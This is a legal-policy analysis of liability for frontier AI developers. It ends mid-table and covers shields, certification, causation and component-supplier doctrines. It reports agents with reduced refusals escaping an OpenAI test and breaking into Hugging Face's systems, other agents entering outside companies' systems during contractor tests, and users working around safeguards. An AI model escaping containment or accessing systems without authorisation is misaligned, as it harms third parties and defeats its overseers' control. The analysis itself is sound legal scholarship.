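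No F had altered these models, no D had deployed them and no U had asked for an attack. A negligence case would centre on OpenAI's own decisions to reduce the models' refusals, to run the test with the barriers it had in place, and to monitor the agents as closely as it did. OpenAI would struggle to argue that the escape was unforeseeable, because in 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues had described a hypothetical case in which researchers ask a model to write a computer worm and the worm escapes the test environment.

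When nobody else shares the loss, B's incentive looks much stronger than in the running example. If B expected a 50% chance of being held liable for such an accident, it would expect to bear 50% of the loss, which is above the 40% at which the $4 million precaution pays for itself. But if only half of the victims who could win sued, B would expect to bear 25% and would skip the precaution.

Hugging Face had not sued by the end of September. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said it lacked the time and resources for a legal fight and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power as compensation, according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*. Hugging Face might also have trouble with the duty of care, because a court could treat its loss as purely financial if it spent money on investigators and staff time but suffered no property damage.

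The first lawsuit came from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group that sued OpenAI in a California state court on September 29, 2026. LASST accepts that the agents did not attack it, but says it was harmed because it had to set aside other work to educate regulators and the public about the incident. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) describes claims under California's Unfair Competition Law and its law against unauthorised computer access, and does not mention negligence. LASST wants an injunction, a court order that would bar OpenAI from knowingly causing unauthorised computer access and from unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

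Even if AB 316 bars OpenAI from blaming its agents, LASST still has to show what OpenAI's employees or officers knew, because it alleges that they caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". A negligence claim by Hugging Face would not require that. It could succeed if OpenAI's staff did not know what the agents were doing but should have been watching them.

### Juries, experts and internal records

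A jury in such a case would have to decide how a careful company contains hundreds of agents that are good at hacking. Few companies have tried, so the jury would have little settled practice to compare with, and two juries could reach opposite verdicts on the same facts. This uncertainty weakens the incentive, because B cannot be sure that a precaution will protect it in court. Suppose the $4 million precaution halves the chance of the $1 billion harm, as before, and also lowers the chance that B is held liable from 50% to 30%. B's expected damages would fall from $3 million to $0.9 million. B would save $2.1 million, which is more than the $1.5 million it would save if juries ignored the precaution, but less than the $3 million it would save if juries always cleared a company that took it.

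Expert witnesses can reduce the uncertainty. Researchers who test models for a living could explain which barriers were available and what they cost. A jury could also use knowledge too recent for any regulation to include, which van der Merwe and colleagues count as an advantage of tort law. However, Ramakrishnan notes that many of the best experts work at the frontier companies, so a plaintiff may struggle to find an equally good independent expert. Legislatures could help by requiring particular precautions. A jury would then mostly have to decide whether B had complied, which is easier than working out what reasonable care required. Laws that only make developers disclose their own precautions help less, because a jury would still have to decide whether those precautions were enough. If Weil is right that courts will check only for established techniques, experts also can't do much about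 missing safety research.

The plaintiff also needs evidence held by the developer, including test results, logs and warnings from staff. A developer may volunteer little of this, as the headline of Forlini (2026) shows: *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Plaintiffs usually seek such evidence through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath, but the documents must still exist by then. In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything relating to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026).

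Discovery is slow and expensive, and a plaintiff whose claim a judge dismisses early may never reach it. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would help here, since the break-in alone could be enough to let a jury decide whether OpenAI took reasonable care. The doctrine might also give plaintiffs less reason to investigate. He takes this drawback seriously because plaintiffs' investigations have exposed dangerous practices in other industries, and several studies have found that companies fear harm to their reputation more than paying damages. But he expects plaintiffs to keep looking for proof of serious wrongdoing because it can bring punitive damages.

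Discovery has another drawback, which no change to the liability rules fully removes. Developers have a reason to run fewer tests if a court may later read the results, and to write vague safety frameworks if a jury may hold them to what they wrote. Ramakrishnan considers this especially worrying because society depends on these companies to find out what their models can do. He therefore wants regulators or independent experts to have the power to check that developers investigate the risks before anyone is hurt.

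## The case for limiting developers' liability for what others do

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting developers from some lawsuits if they pass outside checks. Ball accepts that a developer should face lawsuits if its own model escapes from a test and starts defrauding people, but he objects to holding the developer liable for crimes that others commit using its model.

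### Phones, electricity and intelligence

People cheated by a telephone fraudster cannot sue the phone company. A power company may have to pay when a badly maintained line starts a fire, but nobody would sue it over a customer's misuse of electricity. Ball says the law protects these companies because people use their services for almost everything, good and bad. Making them pay for all the misuse would make them liable for much of what goes wrong in society. He expects AI to become an equally basic service.

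Ball also thinks that foreseeability, which normally limits negligence claims, would do little to limit developers' liability. A railway can cause harm in a limited number of ways, but intelligence is involved in everything people do, so it is hard to name a misuse that the developer of a human-level model could not have foreseen. He imagines a world in which humans still have the minds of apes, until someone finds a spring whose water makes people intelligent and starts to sell it. If the seller were liable for everything the customers then did, the business would soon fail.

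The spring example is a good argument against strict liability for misuse. It is weaker against negligence, because a jury would have to find that the seller should have acted differently, not just that it foresaw some customers would do harm. B can also usually do more to prevent harm than a phone company can, at least if it keeps the weights, since it can scan requests, refuse them and cut off users. Ball himself points out that many of the protected industries are among the most heavily regulated in the country. The comparison therefore supports protecting B only if something other than liability keeps it careful.

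Ball's complaints about courts are harder to answer. Most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so they leave no ruling for other courts to follow. The first real standards for frontier AI might come from a judge and jury with no expertise, in whichever case reached trial first. Juries have also awarded very different sums for similar injuries. Ball adds that one bad ruling could set American developers back months in their competition with China, though whether liability slows innovation is a separate question. The system is also expensive. He says victims receive about half of the money awarded in tort cases, compared with 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

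Lawyers also prefer to sue defendants with money. Ball's example is Manus, an agent that a Chinese start-up built on models from Alibaba and the American frontier developer Anthropic. If a company deployed Manus and somebody got hurt, Anthropic would be the easiest target, whatever its share of the blame.

A developer that fears such suits may refuse too many requests, as in Ramakrishnan's example of medicine doses, or stop releasing weights. Ball argues that any liability regime would amount to strict liability for open-weight models, because a developer that keeps its weights can always take more precautions. This goes too far, since a jury could decide that the benefits of an open release justified it. But B can avoid having to persuade a jury by not releasing the weights. Suppose an open release would bring B $2 million a year in goodwill and new recruits, and add $3 million a year to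 its expected damages. B would lose $1 million a year by releasing the weights, so it would keep them to itself, even if outside researchers would have gained far more than that.

### Certification in return for protection

Under Ball's plan, a legislature would set up a commission to license private certifying bodies, each of which would write its own safety and security standards. Developers could choose whether to seek certification and from which body. A certified developer would undergo an audit every year. In return, nobody could sue it in tort over other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

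Ball wants private certifiers because he expects them to adopt new technology, including AI tools for testing models and monitoring developers, faster than a government agency would. He wants several so that they compete on cost and try different methods. One might specialise in open-weight models and another in start-ups that build agents on heavily modified models.

Competition among certifiers could lead developers to pick the most lenient one. Under Ball's proposal, if a certifier ignored one developer's violations, the commission could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose protection. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid certifiers with bad reputations. Ball calls this a blunt instrument, and a commission might hesitate to use it against a certifier with dozens of clients, most of which had done nothing wrong.

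In the running example, the stranger could recover from a certified B only by proving gross negligence or worse. F could also be certified, perhaps by the body for start-ups, and the stranger could then recover only from D and U without meeting that standard.

The plan would not limit other claims. OpenAI could still be held liable for the Hugging Face intrusion, because Ball's plan keeps developers liable for harm from their own use of their models. The protection also should not cover the accident in which U asks for a faster program and the assistant breaks into a stranger's computers. U did not misuse the assistant in that case, though B would have a reason to argue otherwise.

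Ball suggests some weaker versions of the protection. It could apply only to smaller harms, such as those with less than $500 million in property damage. For larger harms, the developer could lose the protection completely or keep only a presumption that it had taken reasonable care, which the victim could rebut. The presumption could also replace the full protection for every claim, though Ball thinks some companies might then not bother to join.

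### What a shield can buy

Suppose all $20 million of expected yearly harm comes from misuse, and B would bear 25% of it, because it has a 50% chance of being held liable and would then pay for half the harm. The $4 million precaution would halve the expected harm and, as in the earlier example about juries, lower the chance of liability to 30%. Without a shield, B's expected damages are $5 million a year if it skips the precaution. B therefore skips it, because taking it would cost $5.5 million, made up of $4 million for the precaution and $1.5 million in expected damages.

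A shield could change that choice, depending on its conditions. The table uses assumed costs of $500,000 a year for a certifier's audit and $100,000 for publishing a safety document.

| Condition for the shield | B's cheapest choice | B's yearly cost | Yearly expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield available | Skip the precaution | $5 million | $20 million |
| Take the precaution and pass an audit | Take it | $4.5 million | $10 million |
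| Publish a safety document | Publish and skip the precaution | $0.1 million | $20 million |

The liability shield with demanding conditions works because B can rely on it for protection more than it can rely on a jury. If the conditions are undemanding, the shield saves B $4.9 million a year without making anyone safer.

B must also have something to lose without the shield. If it would bear only 15% of the loss, as in the original example, its expected damages are $3 million a year, and it would not spend $4.5 million to avoid them. So a voluntary shield can buy only as much safety as the liability it removes is worth to the developer. People who want demanding certification therefore have a reason to want strong liability for companies that refuse it. (Ball hopes a certificate would also attract corporate customers, which would make B willing to pay more.)

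Certification can also discourage further precautions. Suppose a new safeguard costs $500,000 a year and prevents another $5 million of expected harm. If B bore 15% of the loss, the safeguard would save B $750,000 in damages, so B would buy it. If B were certified, it would save nothing in damages and would wait until its certifier required the safeguard.

### How California's SB 813 lost its shield

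California considered a broader shield than Ball's in SB 813. The bill's sponsor was Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, although he wrote that his paper's views were his own. Fathom also hoped to become one of the certifiers, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

Under the March 2025 version, the state attorney general would have chosen the certifiers. If a model or application was certified, its developers and deployers could have defeated any claim for personal injury or property damage except one for intentional misconduct. The committee's analysis describes a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software and sends its cars out anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not have sued the company or the software's developer. Ball's exception for gross negligence might have let them sue.

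The committee's staff feared that deployers would avoid looking for dangers so that nobody could accuse them of intentional harm. They also doubted that anyone would check the certifiers properly. The certifiers would compete for clients, and each would audit its own independence from the industry. The attorney general could revoke a certifier's designation, but the bill gave little guidance on how to monitor one. Revocation would not have helped people already hurt, because the defence depended on whether the model was certified when the injury happened.

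Trial lawyers and business groups both opposed the bill. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could already consider good private standards, and that victims should not lose their claims when the standards were bad. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were too vague.

The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. A plaintiff could overcome the presumption with contrary evidence, and the bill would give deployers no protection. The presumption was still in the bill in May 2025, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), which covers the version of January 5, 2026, does not list it among the bill's provisions. By then the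 trade group TechNet was objecting that the bill lacked clear incentives.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set the criteria for "independent verification organizations", or expert AI auditors. No company has to hire one. Developers may pay them at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result.

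The law still has one small effect on lawsuits. If a plaintiff claims that a defendant's development, modification or use of AI caused harm, the fact that an audit took place under one of the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". This applies to F and D as well as B. It could help either side, since B can point out that it arranged an audit and the stranger can point to what the auditor found. A court might well have admitted this evidence without the law. The law also says that failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a company liable.

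The incentive is correspondingly small. If having an audit lowered B's chance of liability from 50% to 45% in the original example, B's expected damages would fall from $3 million to $2.7 million a year, so B would pay at most $300,000 for the audit.

### Illinois's shield for the largest disasters

Illinois's *SB3444* (2026), which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, would give developers broader protection from liability on easier conditions. The developer of a frontier model would not be liable for "critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety and security protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also satisfy the publication requirement by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety and security rules or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

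A model would count as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations or its computing cost exceeded $100 million. Critical harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and at least $1 billion in property damage, according to a Wired report quoted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). The Future of Life Institute's catastrophic-harm bill covers nearly the same events and would make B strictly liable for them.

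Ball would consider reducing developers' protection for the largest harms, whereas SB 3444 protects them from liability only for those harms. If B were careless but not reckless, it could owe damages for a $900 million loss but nothing for a $1 billion one. SB 3444 would cover the $1 billion harm in the running example, so taking the $4 million precaution would not reduce the damages B could expect to pay unless a court might find it reckless to omit the precaution.

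Recklessness usually involves ignoring a known, serious risk, so a developer could keep its liability shield more easily if it never tested whether fine-tuning removes its model's safeguards. The bill could therefore give developers another reason to avoid testing, and its publication requirement would do little to correct this. Munis (2026) notes in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that the bill had no means of enforcing the safety plan.

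OpenAI supported SB 3444 at first, telling Wired that the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Until then the company had mostly opposed bills that might have increased developers' liability. Anthropic opposed SB 3444, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". It supported SB 3261 instead, which would require public safety plans and make developers liable when their models cause certain serious harms to children. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that SB 3444 set "the bar very low" because proving intent would be so hard when AI is involved. Weil called the exchange "pretty indefensible".

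OpenAI later withdrew its support for the shield. On May 22, 2026, the Senate returned the bill to its Assignments Committee, the last action the Illinois General Assembly lists.

Texas has enacted a much smaller protection. Its HB 149, in force since January 2026, forbids developing or deploying AI with certain harmful aims, such as encouraging self-harm or crime. A company is not liable under that law for someone else's forbidden use of its system. Only the state attorney general can enforce HB 149, and the defence covers only those enforcement actions, so it would not stop the stranger from suing B for negligence. The White House has proposed a wider rule that would bar states from penalising developers for misuse by third parties.

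### Rules before lawsuits

*We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that developers need outside pressure but that legislatures should set the rules before courts do. Heavy reliance on tort law is premature, it argues, while safety practices are still changing, and judges probably lack the necessary expertise, a concern Ball shares. It recommends that Congress act rather than the states, which may lack experts to enforce their laws and could leave companies with dozens of different standards.

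Rules have an advantage that does not depend on the quality of judges. A regulator could require the $4 million precaution, even though B would never buy it to avoid damages of 15% of the loss. The regulator could do this before anyone was hurt, and nobody would have to trace harm back to B. But the regulator would need to know which precautions work, and Ball, who is sceptical of lawsuits, still thinks courts can learn from harms that have happened.

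So far, the main state laws on frontier models mostly let developers choose their own precautions. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. New York's RAISE Act is similar. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor has signed, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and adds a yearly outside audit. It also requires reports of serious safety incidents, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

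Only the state attorney general can enforce these laws, and none gives victims a right to sue under them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The stranger therefore couldn't sue B just for breaking its own framework, and could only use the breach as evidence of negligence.

The Illinois audits start in 2028. Auditors will have access to all the material they reasonably need, and will report on whether the developer substantially complied with the law, where it fell short and how good its internal controls are. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can see the reports, while the public gets summaries. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly audits too, but California's legislature dropped them, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)*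 (2026).

These audits mainly test compliance, so B may pass easily if its framework promises very little. Anthropic has proposed a harder test, in which an independent evaluator would examine a developer's most capable models and publish any disagreement with the developer's assessment of the risks. That evaluator could report that B's precautions were inadequate even if B had kept every promise.

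It may be hard to find people to do this work. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups opposed another state bill, AB 1405, describing the AI auditing industry as "virtually non-existent", with too few resources and no comprehensive standards. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 has since become law and creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. If a state offered a liability shield to every developer that passed an Illinois-style audit, B could still write an undemanding framework, follow it and pass without taking the $4 million precaution.

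## Assigning responsibility when a model has been modified, built in or resold

If no statute shields B, its best defence will often be that other people acted after it. F altered the model, D sold it on and U asked for the malicious software. Courts developed several doctrines for deciding liability in such chains of events, but did so in cases about phone booths, pumps and rifles, so nobody can be sure how a judge would apply them to B.

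### A crime that B could have expected

A careless party can still be liable when someone else's later crime leads to the harm. If the risk of such a crime is part of what made the earlier conduct careless, courts usually treat that conduct as a legal cause of the harm. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone & Telegraph* (1983), a drunk driver hit a phone booth beside a busy Los Angeles road. The man inside had seen the car coming but could not get the door open. The California Supreme Court still let a jury decide whether the companies responsible for the booth should have foreseen the crash, noting evidence that a car had hit a booth at the same spot before.

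Ball is right that a phone company does not pay for its customers' frauds, but it may have to pay for putting a booth in a dangerous place. For B, a test or log showing that people could already get working malicious software out of its model would be the equivalent of the earlier collision. The more closely that record matches what U did, the less U's crime helps B's defense.

OpenAI is using a user's crime as a defense in asking a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026). It also says that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The first argument would help B less, because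 the model wrote the program itself rather than giving U facts to write it with.

Victims have a harder case when they sue a company for failing to report a dangerous user, because people generally have no duty to protect strangers from one another. Therapists are an exception. Since *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California therapists have had to take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. OpenAI argues that this standard should not apply to it, according to *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026).

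Those suits concern Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where a ChatGPT user killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI had closed the user's account in June 2025 over violent content. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not tell the police because it judged that the material did not amount to an imminent and credible risk. The user came back with a second account. B would rarely know that much about U, since it may see only requests that arrive through D's account. B's lack of knowledge would help it against a claim that it should have reported U, but not against a claim that it released the model carelessly.

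The same conversations can also raise different causal questions for different victims. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. In April 2026 a federal judge let his estate's suit against OpenAI continue alongside a state suit for his mother's estate. The judge reasoned that whether the chatbot caused her death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused his, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. OpenAI can argue that Soelberg's decision to kill his mother came between the chatbot and her death, but it cannot make quite the same argument about his own death.

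### B's model as a part of someone else's product

If a court treats the model as a product, B may argue that it supplied only a component of F's assistant. Section 5 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* makes a component supplier liable if the component itself was defective and the defect caused the harm. The supplier is also liable if it substantially participated in building the component into the finished product, and this combination made the product defective and caused the harm.

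*O'Neil v. Crane* (2012) shows how much protection the rule can give. Crane and another company made valves and pumps for a Navy warship. A man who served on the ship later died of a cancer linked to asbestos, which came from insulation and parts that other companies made. The California Supreme Court ruled for the valve and pump makers, even though they could have foreseen that the Navy would use asbestos with their equipment. They would have been liable only if their own products had contributed substantially to the harm or they had participated substantially in creating the harmful combination.

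B would rely on *O'Neil* if the danger came from something F added. Suppose B's model could write code but not run it, and F connected the model to software that sends programs to other people's computers. Knowing that somebody might do this would not be enough to make B strictly liable.

The stranger would rather rely on *Ramos v. Brenntag* (2016). Ramos, a foundry worker, said he had developed lung disease from handling metals and other materials that the defendants supplied. The same court refused to protect the suppliers, because their materials had allegedly hurt him while his employer was using them as intended. If B sells its model for fine-tuning and ordinary fine-tuning removes the safeguards, the stranger could argue that the model was dangerous when used as intended. B would answer that Ramos was hurt while making a product, whereas the stranger was hurt by F's finished product.

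Which of the two cases applies therefore depends heavily on whether the unmodified base model would have written U's program. If it would have, B would struggle to argue that its component was sound. If not, the stranger needs to show why F's work removed the protection so easily, or how far B helped with it.

### What F changed, and what B told it

New York and California could treat F's fine-tuning quite differently. In New York's *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker's hand went through it. The state's highest court held that the manufacturer was not responsible for the defect this substantial alteration created, even if it had known what its customer was doing. The court did not require manufacturers to design safety features that nobody could get around.

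In California, an alteration frees the manufacturer from liability only if it was the sole cause of the harm and was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. B could hardly prove that about fine-tuning, which is a normal use of its model and can weaken safeguards by accident. The Future of Life Institute's product bill treats routine fine-tuning in much the same way. Williams and colleagues add that a legitimate improvement in a model's abilities can also create danger, so F may raise the risk without touching a safeguard.

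New York's rule has limits. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the same court let a claim proceed over a forklift sold with an easily removable overhead guard, because a jury could find that the maker had designed the forklift for use without the guard. If B offers approved customers a setting that turns off a filter, turning the filter off looks more like removing the forklift's guard than cutting the hole in the safety gate.

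A manufacturer may also have to warn people about alterations for which it would not otherwise be liable. *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998) allowed a failure-to-warn claim in New York after a grocery shop had removed the guard from a meat grinder. But B has no way to warn the stranger, who has never heard of B, so it could only warn F and hope that F would act.

Under *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), a supplier in California can meet its duty to warn by relying on an informed intermediary. The supplier must either warn the buyer adequately or sell to one that already understands the danger, and in both cases it must actually and reasonably rely on the buyer to pass the warning on. The defendant in *Webb* was a broker that supplied asbestos to the manufacturer Johns-Manville. It lost because, although Johns-Manville knew a great deal about asbestos, the broker had not shown that it relied on Johns-Manville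 to warn anyone.

F is much less well informed than Johns-Manville was, because it may know little about how B built the model. B's position would be strongest if B had given F the results of its fine-tuning tests and a way to repeat them on F's version. An instruction in the terms of service to use the model safely would help B little. Because U wanted to do harm, a warning that F merely passed on to U would not have protected anyone.

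### Supplying someone known to be dangerous

Negligent entrustment applies when someone supplies a thing to a person they know, or have reason to know, is likely to use it dangerously. It can apply even if the thing itself has no defect. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), a shop sold a rifle to a visibly drunk man, who shot his former girlfriend with it. The Florida Supreme Court held that she could recover damages from the shop.

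A suit filed against OpenAI in April 2026 makes comparable allegations. According to the complaint, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), an automated system flagged a user for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated his account, but an employee reviewed his conversations the next day and restored it. In November 2025 his former girlfriend reported that he was using ChatGPT to harass her. OpenAI allegedly called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but took no action, and he went on to make death threats. If this is true, OpenAI had more warning than the shop assistant. It also had more chances to act, because it could have ended his access at any time.

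B might object that entrustment covers only physical things and that access to a model is a service, but a court could still consider the same facts under ordinary negligence. The claim would then depend on who knew about U. If D had received complaints about U and kept quiet, the plaintiff has a claim against D. The plaintiff has a claim against B only if B itself knew something about U, or knew that D ignored such complaints.

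### Google's part in the Character.AI case

One court, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, has considered a company in something like B's position, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, killed himself after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character A.I. app. His mother sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The founders had developed a conversational model called LaMDA at Google, which declined to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left in 2021. Google later supplied Character Technologies with cloud computing, and in August 2024 it rehired the founders as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal.

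In May 2025 the judge let the claim against Google as a component maker continue. For that decision, she assumed that the mother's allegations were true. Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had only used similar technology that Google had made public. But the complaint alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and that the app could not have existed without Google's computing power. Together these allegations supported the claim that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app.

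The judge contrasted this with an older case in which a supplier that helped a carmaker design car seats had not participated enough to be liable. Renting out computers does not obviously involve a supplier more deeply in a product's design than helping to design the seats did, and another court might disagree with the judge. Google denied having created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

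The mother also accused Google of aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of another party's wrongdoing and substantial help with it. The judge inferred from Google's internal research into the dangers of its models that the company may have known. She also found that it may have substantially helped by tailoring cloud services to Character Technologies' needs. In contrast, Twitter was not liable in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), where the terrorist group Islamic State had used the platform on the same terms as everyone else. The finding on Google's knowledge might not have survived a trial. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the judge could not yet consider evidence of what either company had done to fix the problems after 2021.

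The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The design claims concerned features such as the lack of age checks, the chatbots' human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent content. The case settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, so no jury decided what Google had contributed.

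If other courts follow *Garcia*, B's liability will depend heavily on how it supplies its model. When F fine-tunes through B's API, B provides the model, the computers and perhaps some engineering advice, much as Google allegedly did. B's risk would be lower if it offered F only a standard service open to any customer. B therefore has a reason not to work closely with F, even though doing so might be the best way to find out how fine-tuning has changed the model.

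### The cases against OpenAI

The distinction between design and content has since helped plaintiffs in a social media case. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman through features such as infinite scroll (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications*). In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed her regardless of its content (Mondaq, *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*). Meta expects to win on appeal.

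OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT is a product. In February 2026 a San Francisco court ordered the coordination of twelve suits over psychological harm and deaths, and in its filings there OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Four of the eight suits in the original request for coordination also rely on a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). If OpenAI broke that law, the breach could help to establish negligence.

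Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three more suits in October that it expects to join the group. Families were still pursuing their claims on December 1, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026). A verdict would show how juries judge a chatbot's design. But the cases have no F or D, because OpenAI both trained ChatGPT's models and supplied the service directly to users, so even a clear win for the families would not test B's best arguments.

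### Finding out what produced the output

All these doctrines depend on facts that may be hard to establish. The base model, F's training data, D's settings and U's persistence might all have contributed to the malicious program, and each company holds different evidence.

| What the court needs to know | Evidence that would help | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| Did B's model write the program? | Records of requests and outputs | D, and B if it hosts the model |
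| Would the base model have written it? | The same requests, put to a saved copy | B |
| Did fine-tuning make the difference? | F's training data, and the same requests put to F's version | F, and B if F used its API |
| Did D's settings matter? | D's instructions to the model, its filters and the tools it allowed | D |
| Did U work around a safeguard? | The whole conversation, including failed attempts | D, and B if it hosts the model |

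The tests require exact copies of both models and D's settings from the day of U's request. They must also be repeated many times, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. Suppose an expert puts U's request to each version a thousand times, and the base model writes the program in 2% of attempts while F's version writes it in 60%. F's fine-tuning clearly made the model more likely to write the program.

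But the stranger's complaint against B is that its safeguard was too easy to remove. The expert therefore repeats F's fine-tuning on a copy of B's model with a sturdier safeguard, and this version writes the program in only 10% of attempts. If U succeeded on the first try, the sturdier safeguard would probably have prevented the harm. It would have stopped 50 of every 60 successes that occurred with the original safeguard, or 83%, and the stranger needs to show only that prevention was more likely than not.

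Now suppose U was prepared to try 20 times. If the attempts are independent, U would have an 88% chance of getting the program at least once, even with the sturdier safeguard (1 − 0.9²⁰). On these figures, the stranger's argument fails if U would have made seven or more attempts. B could therefore win the case with a log of U's failed requests. The stranger would then do better to bring a claim against whoever was watching the account, arguing that they should have noticed the repeated refusals and cut U off.

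Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, doubt that such exercises can work. They argue that a modern AI agent chooses how to pursue a user's goal and changes course as the two interact, so nobody can reliably separate the human contribution from the machine's. In tort, they would replace the search for causes with strict or no-fault schemes covering whole enterprises or sectors. Their objection is strong when an agent has spent days working on live websites that have since changed, because no one can rerun the episode. It is weaker for U's short conversation. A court needs to decide only whether a particular precaution would probably have stopped the program, not what percentage of it came from each party.

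Courts can also shift the burden of proof. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, and nobody could tell whose pellet hit his eye. The California Supreme Court made each hunter liable unless he could prove he was not responsible. The stranger could use this rule if D's product sent some requests to B's model and others to a competitor's, B and the competitor were both careless, and D kept no record of which model answered.

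Logs are already important in the Tumbler Ridge suits. On December 3, 2026, a federal judge ordered most of the killer's conversations with ChatGPT placed on the public record, Infobae reports. OpenAI had wanted them sealed, but the judge let it withhold only practical instructions for making weapons and one person's name. Experts who work for neither side will be able to read how the model responded. In B's case, the stranger may have to get the records from D, a small business that could have deleted them months earlier.

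### When a contractor runs the test

A model can also pass from its developer to a company that tests it. In 2026, Meta's and Google's models entered the systems of outside companies during tests run by the contractor Irregular. The dispute between developer and tester is about who controlled what. A developer would say that the tester built the test environment and should have kept it closed. The tester would ask what the developer had told it about the model's abilities, who had decided which safeguards to switch off, and who was supposed to monitor the test.

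An injured outsider might not need to settle that dispute before suing the developer. A company is not normally liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, but courts make an exception for work that is especially dangerous without proper precautions. Testing whether a model can break into computers could well fall under that exception. The developer would then be liable for the tester's carelessness even if it had chosen the tester carefully, though it could try to recover the money from the tester.

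OpenAI cannot blame a tester for the Hugging Face intrusion, because it ran the test itself. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued the company over the intrusion, alleging that it knowingly tested dangerous technology without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. TV3's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme* reports his claim that the attack was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that all the main AI laboratories face. That may be a fair objection to the choice of defendant, but a careful laboratory should foresee a problem that common.

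### Dividing $100 million

Suppose the victims win $100 million, and the jury assigns 30% of the responsibility to B, 50% to F, 20% to D and none to U. F is insolvent. States differ on who bears F's $50 million share, and a state's rule can more than triple what B has to pay.

Under several liability, B pays only its own $30 million and the victims lose F's share. Some states instead spread F's share among the solvent defendants in proportion to their own shares. B has 30 of the remaining 50 percentage points, so it pays $60 million and D pays $40 million. Under joint and several liability, the victims can collect the whole $100 million from B. B can then recover D's $20 million from D, if D has the money.

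The last two columns of the table apply these results to the $4 million precaution, assuming that B has a 50% chance of being liable, as in the original example, and that F can never pay.

| Rule | B finally pays | D finally pays | Victims go without | Part of the loss B expects to bear | Worth $4 million? |
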